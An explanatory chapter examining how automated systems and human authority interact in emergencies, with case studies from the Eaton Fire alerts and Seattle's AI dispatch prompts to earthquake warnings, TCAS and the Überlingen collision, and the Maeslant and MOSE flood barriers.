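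A trigger can also miss a disaster completely. In August 2024, a few weeks after the second Jamuna payment, sudden floods around Feni in south-eastern Bangladesh affected more than five million people. The Jamuna scheme released nothing for them because its gauge is on a different river elsewhere in the country. CERF can still fund emergencies after they begin, so a missed trigger delays its help without ruling it out. Any fund that relies on triggers needs someone with the authority to pay when no trigger has been met.

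### Why western Altadena was warned late

On the evening of 7 January 2025, the Eaton Fire broke out in the hills above Altadena, a community north-east of Los Angeles. Winds near the fire reached 90 miles an hour. Los Angeles County later hired a consulting firm, McChrystal Group, to review how the county had alerted and evacuated people during this fire and the Palisades Fire, which started the same day.

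The county used Genasys software, which divides the area into numbered zones and sends messages to phones in the zones an operator selects. An evacuation *warning* tells people to prepare to leave, and an *order* tells them to go. That night, fire and sheriff's commanders chose the zones and the county's Office of Emergency Management sent the messages. But McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found that county policies contradicted one another about who could decide on warnings and orders.

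Lake Avenue separates eastern Altadena from western Altadena. The times below come from an extract of the review published by Los Angeles County.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.45 p.m. | Wind grounds all aircraft, so commanders can no longer watch the fire from the air |
| 6.48 p.m. | The first alert goes to 12 zones, including Altadena east of Lake Avenue |
| 10.50 p.m. | Callers to 911, the US emergency number, report fire west of Lake Avenue |
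| Just before midnight | Fire staff in the field suggest evacuating the foothills further west, as they later recall; command staff don't remember this |
| 12.55 a.m. | A building west of Lake Avenue is on fire, the first that inspectors later confirmed |
| 2.18 a.m. | Fire staff report by radio that the fire front seems to be moving west |
| About 3.00 a.m. | Commanders direct the Office to send new warnings and orders |
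| 3.25 a.m. | The first alert goes to zones west of Lake Avenue |
| After 5.00 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

The alert reached western Altadena more than four and a half hours after the first calls and two and a half hours after the first confirmed building fire. The county's extract stresses that the alert still came before the fire front. But wind-blown embers were igniting houses ahead of the front, so commanders who waited for it to approach were using the wrong measure of danger. All but one of the Eaton Fire's 19 known deaths were west of Lake Avenue.

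After the radio report at 2.18, commanders took about 42 minutes to direct the new messages, and relaying and sending them took another 25. Faster software could have saved at most those 25 minutes. Most of the delay came earlier, while commanders still believed that everyone at risk had been told. ABC7's *After-action report on LA County January wildfires finds 'series of weaknesses'* (2025) notes that the review does not explain why the orders came hours after people had reported flames in the area.

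It might have helped if the county had agreed on a trigger beforehand, such as ordering people out of a zone once one building there was burning in winds this strong. Under that rule, if commanders had learned of the 12.55 fire immediately and the order had still taken 25 minutes to send, residents would have received it at 1.20, about two hours sooner. A trigger based on 911 calls would have come even earlier, but none of the places that the 10.50 p.m. callers named appear in the later damage inspections. That is a reason to issue warnings based on such calls but require confirmation before ordering people out, since a needless warning does much less harm than a late one.

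#### Software, authority and staff

Commanders deciding whether to evacuate western Altadena lacked information and had no agreed rule for acting on the little they had. Nothing in the timeline suggests that any of them overrode a computer's advice to evacuate. Reviewers later used images from FireGuard, a National Guard satellite programme, to work out when the fire front had crossed Lake Avenue. Satellite data are especially valuable when aircraft can't fly, but they help only if they reach the people choosing which zones to evacuate. McChrystal Group found that the agencies in the unified command had unequal access to tools and that outdated systems kept departments from sharing what they knew.

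The county was also short-staffed. The Office of Emergency Management had 37 full-time staff for a county of nearly ten million, and law enforcement had more than 900 vacancies. WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports that the county had expanded its Genasys contract only in November and had trained four staff by the time the fires began. The switch from an older system, CodeRED, left a gap, but this did not seem to cause significant problems, according to the summary of findings from Los Angeles County (2025). The Office was able to send messages, and sent 158 evacuation notices for the Eaton Fire, but nobody told it to send any between 1.12 and 3.00 a.m.

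Even a prompt order would not have reached everyone. Power cuts had darkened the streets, some older residents were not following alerts on their phones, and a phrase spreading on social media, "The fire is moving east", had reassured people in the west. Los Angeles County's *Joint Feasibility and Status Report on Implementation of After-Action Report (AAR) Recommendations* (August 2026) attributed the gaps the fires had exposed to structural and capacity limits.

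### An alert sent to the whole county

Two days after the Eaton Fire began, software caused the opposite mistake. At about 4 p.m. on 9 January, the county meant to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge, but the warning went to phones across the whole county.

Robert Garcia, a member of Congress from the area, published an investigation in May 2025. It found that the employee had drawn the correct area in the Genasys software. The outline did not reach the federal system that passes alerts to mobile networks, probably because of a network fault, and without it the warning went to everyone. Staff cancelled the warning within about three minutes but took about 20 minutes to send a correction. The message did not name the fire or the place in danger, so people far away could not tell that it wasn't meant for them. Some phones kept receiving stray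 copies into the next day.

The right person had checked and authorised this warning. She could not have caught the error by checking more carefully, because the map on her screen was correct. The safeguard had to be in the software, which should refuse to send an alert that has lost its outline and tell the operator at once. If she didn't notice the refusal, a false alarm would become a missed warning, which could be worse.

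The false alarm may also have made later warnings less effective, since people who receive a mistaken evacuation notice have some reason to doubt the next one.

### Prompts for 911 dispatchers in Seattle

Dispatchers decide much faster than fire commanders, and many times in a shift. In Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti has monitored medical calls for years. According to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), the Fire Department at first used it only to check completed calls. Since December 2023, the software has also prompted dispatchers during calls. If it classifies a problem as minor, it displays a message suggesting that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away.

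In the terms used for the flood room, the machine recommends and a person approves. The department says that dispatchers have the final say and that it doesn't penalise them for ignoring a prompt. Both matter, but neither shows whether dispatchers use their authority well.

The department credits the prompts with a 32 per cent increase in calls sent to the nurse line, though a Corti news release had said 50 per cent. If the additional callers have minor problems, dispatchers had been under-using the nurse line, and the prompts have freed ambulances for sicker people. If some of them need an ambulance quickly, the prompts are causing commission errors. The increase would be the same in both cases, and the department has no figures on what happened to patients. The prompts were also meant to get dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but they did not.

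A wrong transfer can be serious because the nurse line is exempt from the city's usual limits on ambulance response times. In 2022 a retired woman, Pamela Hogan, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her, and was later found dead at home. Her estate is suing. The live prompts began the following year, so they did not affect her case, but the same exemption now applies to callers whom the software flags.

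In KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026), Fire Chief Harold Scoggins confirms that dispatchers make the final decision but acknowledges a gap in how the department tracks these calls. That gap weakens the dispatchers' control as well as the city's oversight, because a dispatcher who never hears what happened to the people she transferred can't learn which prompts to distrust. All the live prompts also steer her towards the nurse line, so none helps her recognize a caller who sounds well but is seriously ill.

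Some groups of callers may face a higher risk than others. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that in 2019 a city technology officer warned the Fire Department that AI could introduce bias linked to accent, disability or race. She also recommended planning how to tell the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The department acted on neither the warning nor the recommendation before it switched on the live prompts. Experts have called for the department to suspend the prompts until the city completes a public evaluation. Nobody has published error rates for different groups of callers, so the size of any bias is unknown.

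The department has been more cautious with a tool that has less influence on patient care. In August 2026 it began piloting another Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) requires crews to tell patients about the software and to stop using it if they object. Crew members correct the transcript before a language model extracts the medical details, then check those details before copying them into the record. They have time for this because they are writing up notes. A dispatcher has much less time while a caller is on the line, so most checks of the dispatch tool have to happen before and after the call.

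#### Other uses in dispatch centres

Other centres have started with non-emergency calls. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, uses an AI voice agent called Ava on its non-emergency line. When a reporter made a mock call about a car parked in a fire lane, Ava took the details in about three minutes and said a dispatcher would review them, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Aurelian, which makes Ava, says it is used in about 15 states. The county is also testing the company's second tool, Cora, on real emergencies. KIRO 7 describes Cora as a co-pilot that logs notes and addresses and brings up reference material dispatchers would otherwise look for in a binder, but doesn't tell them what to say.

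These tools are easier to justify than Seattle's prompts, since a mistake about a parked car does little harm and a dispatcher can ignore an unhelpful reference page. Their main benefit may be the time they save. NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from a US government telecommunications agency, recommends diverting non-urgent calls automatically during storms, when damage reports and questions about the weather can overwhelm a centre. Some callers may ring the wrong number in a real emergency or describe the emergency badly, so the voice agent needs a quick way to pass callers to a person.

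### Writing alerts with a chatbot

In October 2026 an emergency manager in Alabama wanted people in his county to take Hurricane Isaias seriously, so he asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might hit the coast. He published the graphic, but it was wrong. Bittle (2026) describes the incident in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* and reports that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, though experts believe that many state and local staff use it anyway.

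Officials have good reason to want help writing alerts, because they often use jargon or leave out information that seems obvious to them. The Kenneth Fire warning shows how much confusion a vague message can cause. A chatbot can turn an official's notes into plain sentences in seconds. The Alabama manager also let it supply the meteorology, which he was not equipped to check.

An agency could allow the first use and forbid the second. The official would enter the hazard, the place, the time and the action people should take, using the official forecast or information from the incident commander, and the software would only arrange them into a message. Before sending it, the official would compare those four items with the original, which takes seconds and requires no knowledge of meteorology. If the agency instead banned the software and staff quietly used it anyway, there would be no such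 check, and supervisors wouldn't know which alerts to examine.

### What ambulance crews say about stress and reliance

For *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians in the summer of 2025 about their work and their views of AI. Nineteen worried about accuracy and invented output, 15 feared that AI would add to their mental load or distract them, and nine warned of over-reliance and loss of skills, particularly among less experienced colleagues. Nine asked who would be liable for a mistake. One clinician said that if he followed the AI's choice of protocol and it was wrong, he would be held responsible.

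Several said that under stress they fall back on their training and follow the protocol. Hou and colleagues connect this with an earlier simulation in which paramedics treated a cardiac patient. High stress did not affect their well-rehearsed checklist steps, but it worsened their communication, recall of the case and overall performance. If crews do rely on their training under stress, those who have let software choose the protocol for years may have less to fall back on when the software fails.

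Hou and colleagues did not measure stress or reliance, so their interviews are evidence only of what clinicians expect. Few participants used AI on calls, and the 12 with basic certification had an average of only 2.4 years' experience. The paper cites earlier laboratory studies for the claim that time pressure increases reliance. In those studies, people followed AI suggestions more when they had little time to look at the problem first, and less blindly when they had enough time to evaluate the suggestion afterwards.

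The paper is also inconsistent about when crews would want help. In its design advice, it says crews rarely imagined using AI while assessing and treating patients on the scene, and it recommends that software stop prompting them during the most serious emergencies. But ten of the 11 uses crews proposed, such as calculating doses and interpreting heart tracings, would help while they assess and treat patients. The interviewers had asked crews to imagine an AI that was always right, which may explain the difference, since crews might welcome that AI's help at a cardiac arrest and still be right to silence one that makes mistakes.

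Nineteen of the 25 described the information they get from callers and dispatchers as unreliable. One had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. A caller can mislead both the dispatcher and the software listening to the call, as happened with the flood officer and the model that relied on one jammed gauge. The crew's examination of the patient is the first independent check, and a caller sent to the nurse line may wait hours for it.

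### How strong is the evidence that these tools help?

For a tool to save lives, its output has to be accurate, people have to make better decisions because of it, and those decisions have to reach the public in time. Most research on AI in disasters measures only accuracy.

*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies. Its examples of decision support include a system that sorted tweets after an earthquake in Pakistan and scored 80 per cent on a measure of how well it ranked relevant tweets above irrelevant ones. Another system classified disaster videos with up to 73 per cent accuracy, and a language model drafted response plans within seconds. None of these results shows that anyone was rescued sooner or that a commander chose a better plan. The review was meant to exclude purely theoretical papers, yet it describes several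 of its sources as mainly conceptual, including a framework with little empirical testing and a model of emergency logistics with no quantitative results.

High accuracy can also be misleading when the danger is rare. One study in the review reports 99 per cent accuracy in detecting wildfires. Suppose a detector is right 99 per cent of the time both when there is a fire and when there isn't, and one camera image in 1,000 shows a fire. Among 1,000 images it will probably find the one fire and raise about ten false alarms, so roughly nine in ten of its alarms will be false. The detector could still be very useful to a dispatcher who can check an image in a few seconds, but ordering an evacuation after every alarm would do serious harm, because most of the evacuations would be needless.

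One result in the review does concern decisions. Participants who had 10 seconds disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time. Those who had 25 seconds disagreed 67 per cent of the time, but still accepted a third of the wrong predictions. The researchers proposed giving people more time when the AI is less confident. Dispatch software could similarly show fewer prompts and keep them for calls in which the dispatcher has time to ask another question.

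The European Commission's emergency response centre asked a group of academies for a wider assessment. The result, SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), concludes that AI does best at standardised tasks with a lot of data, such as environmental monitoring, early warning and finding damage in satellite images. Forecasting river levels on the Jamuna is a task of this kind. The report also concludes that AI is not yet well suited to new situations, highly varied contexts or moral trade-offs. Such problems include deciding how many false evacuations to accept in Altadena and judging whether a frightened caller can safely wait.

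SAPEA's working group wrote the review in under six months and chose not to rate individual products, partly because a tool that works in one river basin may fail in another. The group also points out that crisis management lacks medicine's long tradition of randomised trials. The review's conclusions are a sensible guide to where AI is likely to help, but they don't show whether Seattle's prompts help.

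Such trials are possible in emergency medicine. One in Copenhagen found that dispatchers did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests when software alerted them, even though the software was good at detecting them. Seattle could test its prompts by showing them on randomly chosen shifts and following up every caller dispatchers transfer. By the earlier rule of thumb, about 300 consecutive transfers without a dangerous mistake would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent are dangerous. A busy dispatch centre can collect that many cases, whereas a county has too few floods to do so.

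## Emergency actions that run without approval

A 911 dispatcher can ask the caller another question before following a prompt, but an earthquake may leave less time than a person needs to read a screen. Engineers therefore let the warning system act alone once its estimate passes a threshold. People keep authority over the system by setting the threshold and limiting what the system can do beforehand, and by cancelling mistaken actions and investigating them afterwards.

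### From the first tremor to a braking train

An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel at about 6 km a second and rarely do much damage, and S waves, which travel at about 3.5 km a second and shake the ground much harder. A warning system detects the P waves and tries to alert people before the S waves arrive.

Japan has had a public earthquake warning system since 2007, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). Seismometers near the source detect the P waves, and software estimates where the earthquake began, how large it is and how hard each district will shake. The system issues a warning if it predicts shaking of at least "lower 5" on Japan's intensity scale, which goes up to 7, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The warning goes to phones, television stations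 and public loudspeakers, and railways can use it to stop trains. On bullet-train lines, a seismic alarm cuts power to the overhead wires, and the emergency brakes come on without the driver acting.

Suppose an earthquake starts 100 km from a city and 12 km from the nearest seismometer. The P waves reach the seismometer after two seconds. If the software needs five seconds of data and the alert takes three seconds to arrive, people in the city get about 19 seconds of warning before the S waves arrive. A duty seismologist who took 20 seconds to check the estimate would use up all of that time. Towns within 35 km of the epicenter get no warning even from the automatic system, and each extra second of delay adds 3.5 km to that radius.

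Even a good earthquake warning rarely gives a fast train time to stop. A train travelling at 300 km/h that slows by 3 km/h every second needs 100 seconds to stop. With ten seconds' warning, it is still travelling at 270 km/h when the shaking starts, though its kinetic energy has fallen by 19 per cent. In the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, no bullet train carrying passengers derailed. Automatic braking probably helped, but the railways had also strengthened their viaducts.

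#### Choosing the trigger

In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, California, set off alerts to more than a million people, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts* (2026). Many of them felt almost nothing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that people as far away as Oakland received the message because "weak" shaking is enough to trigger it. That threshold is reasonable for phones under the cost-loss rule, since taking cover for a few seconds is a minor disruption. A railway has reason to set a higher threshold, because an emergency stop can injure standing passengers and delay a whole line.

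People also decide how much data the software must have before it acts. On 24 August 2026 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Yibin in Sichuan, China, and a private warning network run by the Institute of Care-life told its users to expect a magnitude 7.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the network estimated 7.7 five seconds after the earthquake began, 6.4 after six seconds and 3.7 after seven. Two more seconds of data would have prevented the panic. But at the wave speed used above, waiting two more seconds before every alert would extend the area without a warning by 7 km around each real earthquake, and the people there are among those who need a warning most.

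### The ShakeAlert false alert

ShakeAlert is the earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington. At 8.06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, it sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. People nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, and the agency cancelled it several minutes later, as Fang (2025) reported in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*.

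In January 2026 the agency published its preliminary findings in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The software had misread data from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border as an earthquake:

- Three stations gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and ShakeAlert's data centres.
- A fourth had a faulty seismometer.
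- A fifth, in a town, picked up local noise, which is common at urban stations.

ShakeAlert has safeguards against such signals, but they were not enough.

The five stations were not independent, because a single communications fault accounted for three of them. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reports that scientists had traced part of the trouble to a faulty power system at one station, which then caused problems with data transmission. If that station also had the faulty seismometer, one breakdown and some ordinary town noise were enough to produce the alert. The software could guard against this by counting stations that share a communications link as one station, but it would then take longer to detect a real earthquake in areas with few stations.

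Cancelling the alert could do little about its immediate effects. S waves would have taken about a minute and a half to cross 200 miles, so people who had taken cover in San Francisco would have found out by then that nothing was coming. A cancellation is still useful because railways and emergency managers then know they can return to normal. Nobody could have stopped the alert in time, so people had to rely on the limits set beforehand, and the alert was only an instruction to take cover.

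The Washington Times (2025) reports that ShakeAlert had sent more than 170 alerts since 2019 and that this was its first false alarm. That is a rate of about 0.6 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8 per cent. Either rate is low for an action that takes people a few seconds. But the count covers only alerts for earthquakes that never happened, so it doesn't show how often ShakeAlert missed a real earthquake or misjudged its size.

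"Nobody dropped the ball," said Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team. That is a fair account of the morning itself, because no person was involved in sending the alert. But people had designed the safeguards and decided which stations to trust, and they could answer for those choices. Within a week, five members of Congress from California wrote to the agency to ask what the safeguards were and what criteria an alert had to meet before it went out (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

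Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the false alert. In January the agency said it was working to change how the software recognises false triggers, without slowing real alerts. By September 2026 officials were planning a statewide ShakeAlert network for Nevada, according to 2 News Nevada's *Nevada plan aims to bring earthquake early warnings to the state*. More stations would make another false alert less likely if they do not all depend on the same link.

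#### Japan's magnitude 9.9 warning

Japan's system made a larger mistake on 16 October 2026, when at about 12.40 p.m. it warned much of northern and central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake and shaking of up to 7. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9, about 160 km beneath Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and the strongest shaking recorded in Japan was 1. As in Sichuan, the estimate was three magnitudes too high, or about 30,000 times the actual energy.

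The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes. It was the first time Japan had cancelled a public earthquake warning, according to Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026). Alarms had sounded on millions of phones, and some train services were temporarily disrupted. The agency ruled out a cyberattack and began an investigation.

A magnitude of 9.9 should have looked suspicious, because the largest earthquake ever recorded was a 9.5. Engineers could have the software reject impossible estimates, but a huge earthquake might also produce an impossible first estimate, and sending no warning would then be far worse than a false alarm. It would be safer for the software to send the warning and immediately call a seismologist, who might cancel the warning in one minute instead of eight.

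### What TCAS tells pilots

Aircraft collision warnings also leave only seconds to respond, but most still need a pilot to act. After mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, the United States required large aircraft to carry a system that works independently of air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It first warns pilots of nearby traffic. If a collision looks likely, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to change or limit their climb or descent, for instance to descend at 1,500 feet a minute or more.

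To choose an advisory, TCAS first calculates how much vertical distance there would be between the two aircraft if its own aircraft climbed or descended, and picks the direction that gives more. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart, 400 feet in one example. Both steps assume that the pilot will respond within five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange data so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

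The software uses if-then rules, not machine learning, and its task is narrow. It does not change the aircraft's horizontal course. *AIRHILT* (2025) notes that the software's designers deliberately turned off resolution advisories at low altitude.

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft has it. Worldwide, the mid-air collision rate for passenger and cargo jets has fallen almost a hundredfold since 1970, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Better radar and training also contributed to that fall, so the simulations give a better estimate of TCAS's own effect.

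### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point over Lake Constance, on the German-Swiss border. The table combines times from the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004) with intervals Learmount gives in the aviation magazine *FlightGlobal*.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
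|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a descent | – |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS says to climb, but the crew continues down | TCAS says to descend, and the crew does |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend | – |
| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS says to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | – | The crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent |
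| 21:35:24 | TCAS says to climb faster | – |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction. In BFU's record of the cockpit conversation, one crew member says that "it" says to climb, and another says that the controller is guiding them down. The controller did not know about either advisory when he gave his two orders. He was working alone because his employer had for years tolerated one controller resting while the other handled night traffic.

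Investigators listed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS advisory as immediate causes. They also blamed the rules for TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had only seconds to decide whether to follow the controller or TCAS, a question that regulators could have settled years earlier. Regulators had already had one serious warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's order instead of its TCAS advisory.

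#### Why the rule matters more than trust

The Boeing's crew trusted TCAS, but the aircraft still collided because the other crew made a different choice. Each crew could have followed its advisory or not, which gives four combinations.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing ignores TCAS and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | They move apart | Tupolev passes above |
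| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Both descend | Tupolev passes below |

The aircraft stay on a collision course only if both descend. If each crew independently follows its advisory with probability p, the chance of this is p × (1 − p). That chance is 9 per cent when 10 per cent of crews follow advisories, rises to 25 per cent when half do, and falls back to 9 per cent only when 90 per cent do. More trust in advisories can therefore make conflicting orders more dangerous, unless nearly all crews trust them. A rule that all crews follow TCAS brings the chance close to zero, and so would a rule that all crews follow the controller, if he always spoke in time.

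There are good reasons to put TCAS ahead of the controller. The units on the two aircraft coordinate their advisories and reassess them every second, while the controller may not know that an advisory exists. TCAS also works when the controller has missed the conflict. Under the present rule, as the airline association IATA sets it out, pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must tell the controller immediately if they have to depart from instructions. Avoiding the ground still comes first, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

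The controller loses authority over the aircraft's height only briefly. When TCAS signals that the conflict is over, pilots return to the level the controller last assigned. In European data, advisories lasting at least eight seconds averaged 13 to 29 seconds, depending on the type.

### How often pilots follow the advisory

Those data come from Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. In a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace, they found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could assess 1,032 of these, using two methods.

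| Share of advisories followed correctly | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict method | 38% | 55% |
| Method that allows for reaction time and acceleration | 55% | 54% |

The strict method is too harsh at eight seconds. A pilot in level flight who reacts in the expected five seconds needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so he fails even if he does everything right. Under the fairer method, about six in seven pilots were moving in the right direction at eight seconds, including the 31 per cent of all pilots who were moving too slowly.

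The results were worse for the most urgent advisories. Pilots correctly followed no more than a third of instructions to climb or descend, regardless of the method or how long they had. When TCAS strengthened or reversed its first advisory, pilots responded wrongly in more than half of cases, though there were few such cases. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, the assumed response time for a changed advisory is only 2.5 seconds.

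Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply. Compliance was poor even at high altitude, where it is harder for pilots to see the other aircraft and judge for themselves, so the common explanation that they rely on their own view may not fully explain the failures. False alarms may be part of the reason, since Katz and colleagues report that TCAS produces many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace. Many advisories also tell pilots to level off when they are already about to do so, so they may see no need to hurry. Whatever the cause, a rule about whose order to follow doesn't ensure that pilots carry out the order well.

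Airbus has responded by automating more of the manoeuvre. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist* reports that its A380 and A350 can fly the required climb or descent without any action by the pilot, partly because Airbus feared that pilots would respond slowly or wrongly. Inagaki makes a similar case for letting a machine act when a person has no time to. Airlines can also train crews better if they know how those crews perform, and IATA planned to add the fairer of the two measures to its shared safety data in 2025.

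Somebody also has to check that the system is on and in the right mode. Over two weeks, 0.6 per cent of European airline flights had TCAS in a mode that gives no resolution advisories, and 1.4 per cent had it out of service. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most crews using the wrong mode had selected it by mistake.

### Two barriers against the sea

Storm surges develop over hours or days, so a person has time to decide whether to close a flood barrier. The Netherlands nevertheless gave a computer the decision for the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam, while Venice left the decision for its barrier to people.

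#### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier closes automatically when forecasts put the water more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres above it at Dordrecht. The public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, which owns the barrier, explains in *Maeslant Barrier* that a team watches the process whenever flooding is expected and can intervene by hand.

CGI, which built the decision software, says manual control would have limited the barrier's reliability because people get one decision in every 1,000 wrong. But CGI was selling the automated alternative, and human error rates vary with the task and conditions. A rested engineer comparing a forecast with a fixed number has a much easier job than a pilot with five seconds to respond to an alarm.

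The argument made more sense under the original target, which allowed the barrier to fail to close no more than once in 1,000 attempts. A person who erred that often would use up the whole allowance, leaving none for failures of pumps or gates. But a 2006 review put the barrier's actual failure rate at about one in ten, and years of work have since brought it to about one in 100. At that level, a human error rate of one in 1,000 would add only about a tenth to the total risk. Most of the risk now comes from equipment and software that people have to maintain and repair. Dutch engineers who reviewed the barrier's history in 2008 concluded that people could not be excluded from its operation or its decisions.

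As with the county's flood model, experience alone can't confirm the Maeslant barrier's failure rate. Van den Brink and de Goederen, in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, estimate that a storm will close the barrier about once in ten years. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 attempts would take about 300 closures without a failure, or 3,000 years of storms. Annual test closures would shorten that to nearly three centuries, but they don't take place in a storm. Rijkswaterstaat therefore calculates the risk from a model of the barrier's parts, and the result is too low if the model leaves out a cause of failure. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, recommends including human reliability in the main model and keeping a register of events that earlier calculations missed.

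#### Why MOSE stayed down

Venice's barrier, MOSE, has 78 gates that lie on the seabed at the entrances to the lagoon. On 8 December 2020, two months after the barrier came into use, the gates stayed down while the tide rose to 144 cm above the average level and flooded most of the city.

Operators could raise Venice's MOSE flood gates in about 30 minutes, but they needed 48 hours' notice, partly because of shipping. During the test phase, they raised the gates only if the forecast tide was at least 130 cm. Reuters (2020) puts the forecast at 120 cm, and Water News Europe's *Venice flooded again due to failing procedure* (2020) gives 125 cm. By the time the authorities saw that the forecast was wrong, it was too late, according to ANSA's *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods* (2020).

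Eos' *For Venice's Floodgates to Work, Better Forecasts Are Needed* says that forecasters underestimated the surge by about 5 cm, but that seems to be the gap between the forecast and the trigger. The water rose about 20 cm higher than forecast, so a slightly better forecast might still have led to the wrong decision. Six days earlier, forecasters had overestimated the tide. ANSA's *MOSE raised for 120 cm acqua alta in Venice* (2020) reports that operators raised the gates for a predicted 130 cm and the tide reached 120 cm.

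With errors of that size, it made little sense to treat 125 cm as safe and 130 cm as dangerous. If forecast errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 cm, a tide forecast at 125 cm has a 31 per cent chance of exceeding 130 cm. On that assumption, the cost-loss rule says the operators should have raised the gates unless doing so cost at least 31 per cent of the damage it would prevent. In We are here Venice's *Venice stricken by floods in great barrier grief* (2020), the Venice campaigner Jane Da Mosto blamed the barrier's managers for not understanding the uncertainty in forecasts and asked why they hadn't kept staff on standby.

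The trigger was also high. CNN reports that St Mark's Square begins to flood at 90 cm and almost half of Venice is under water at 130 cm. Even if the tide had stopped at 125 cm, as forecast, the square would have flooded because 125 cm was below the trigger. The plan was to lower the trigger to 110 cm after the test phase. By December 2022, operators were raising the gates for lower tides, including one of 102 cm that reached only 62 cm in the city centre, according to ANSA (2022).

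A computer following the same rule would also have left the gates down, because the forecast didn't reach the trigger in time. Venice needed a procedure that let it revise the decision as the forecast changed. It could have put crews on standby and warned ships two days ahead whenever the forecast exceeded, say, 100 cm, then made the final decision a few hours before the tide. The Maeslant barrier's software can revise its decision because it recalculates the expected water level as new data arrive.

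### What the successful systems have in common

Earthquake warning systems, TCAS and the Maeslant barrier each have a narrow task whose aim hardly varies from one emergency to the next, so their designers could set that aim in advance. None of these tasks involves trading one district's safety against another's or choosing whom to rescue first. An evacuation like Altadena's is harder to automate because commanders must consider blocked roads, frail residents and fires elsewhere.

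The actions are also limited and mostly reversible, so the systems' owners can accept some false alarms. A train can start again, an aircraft can return to its assigned height and a barrier can open once the surge has passed. Patriot missile batteries lack this safeguard because nobody can undo a missile strike on a friendly aircraft. Even a reversible action can have lasting effects. A false earthquake alert may make people trust later warnings less, as the Kenneth Fire message may have done.

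Long testing matters most when people can't intervene. TCAS has decades of flight data, and even small changes to its rules require extensive analysis. The public earthquake systems have issued real alerts for years, but a long record does not rule out a new kind of failure. Japan's system was 19 years old when it issued the magnitude 9.9 warning. MOSE was still in its test phase when Venice flooded, and its operators had not yet learned how much forecast error to allow for.

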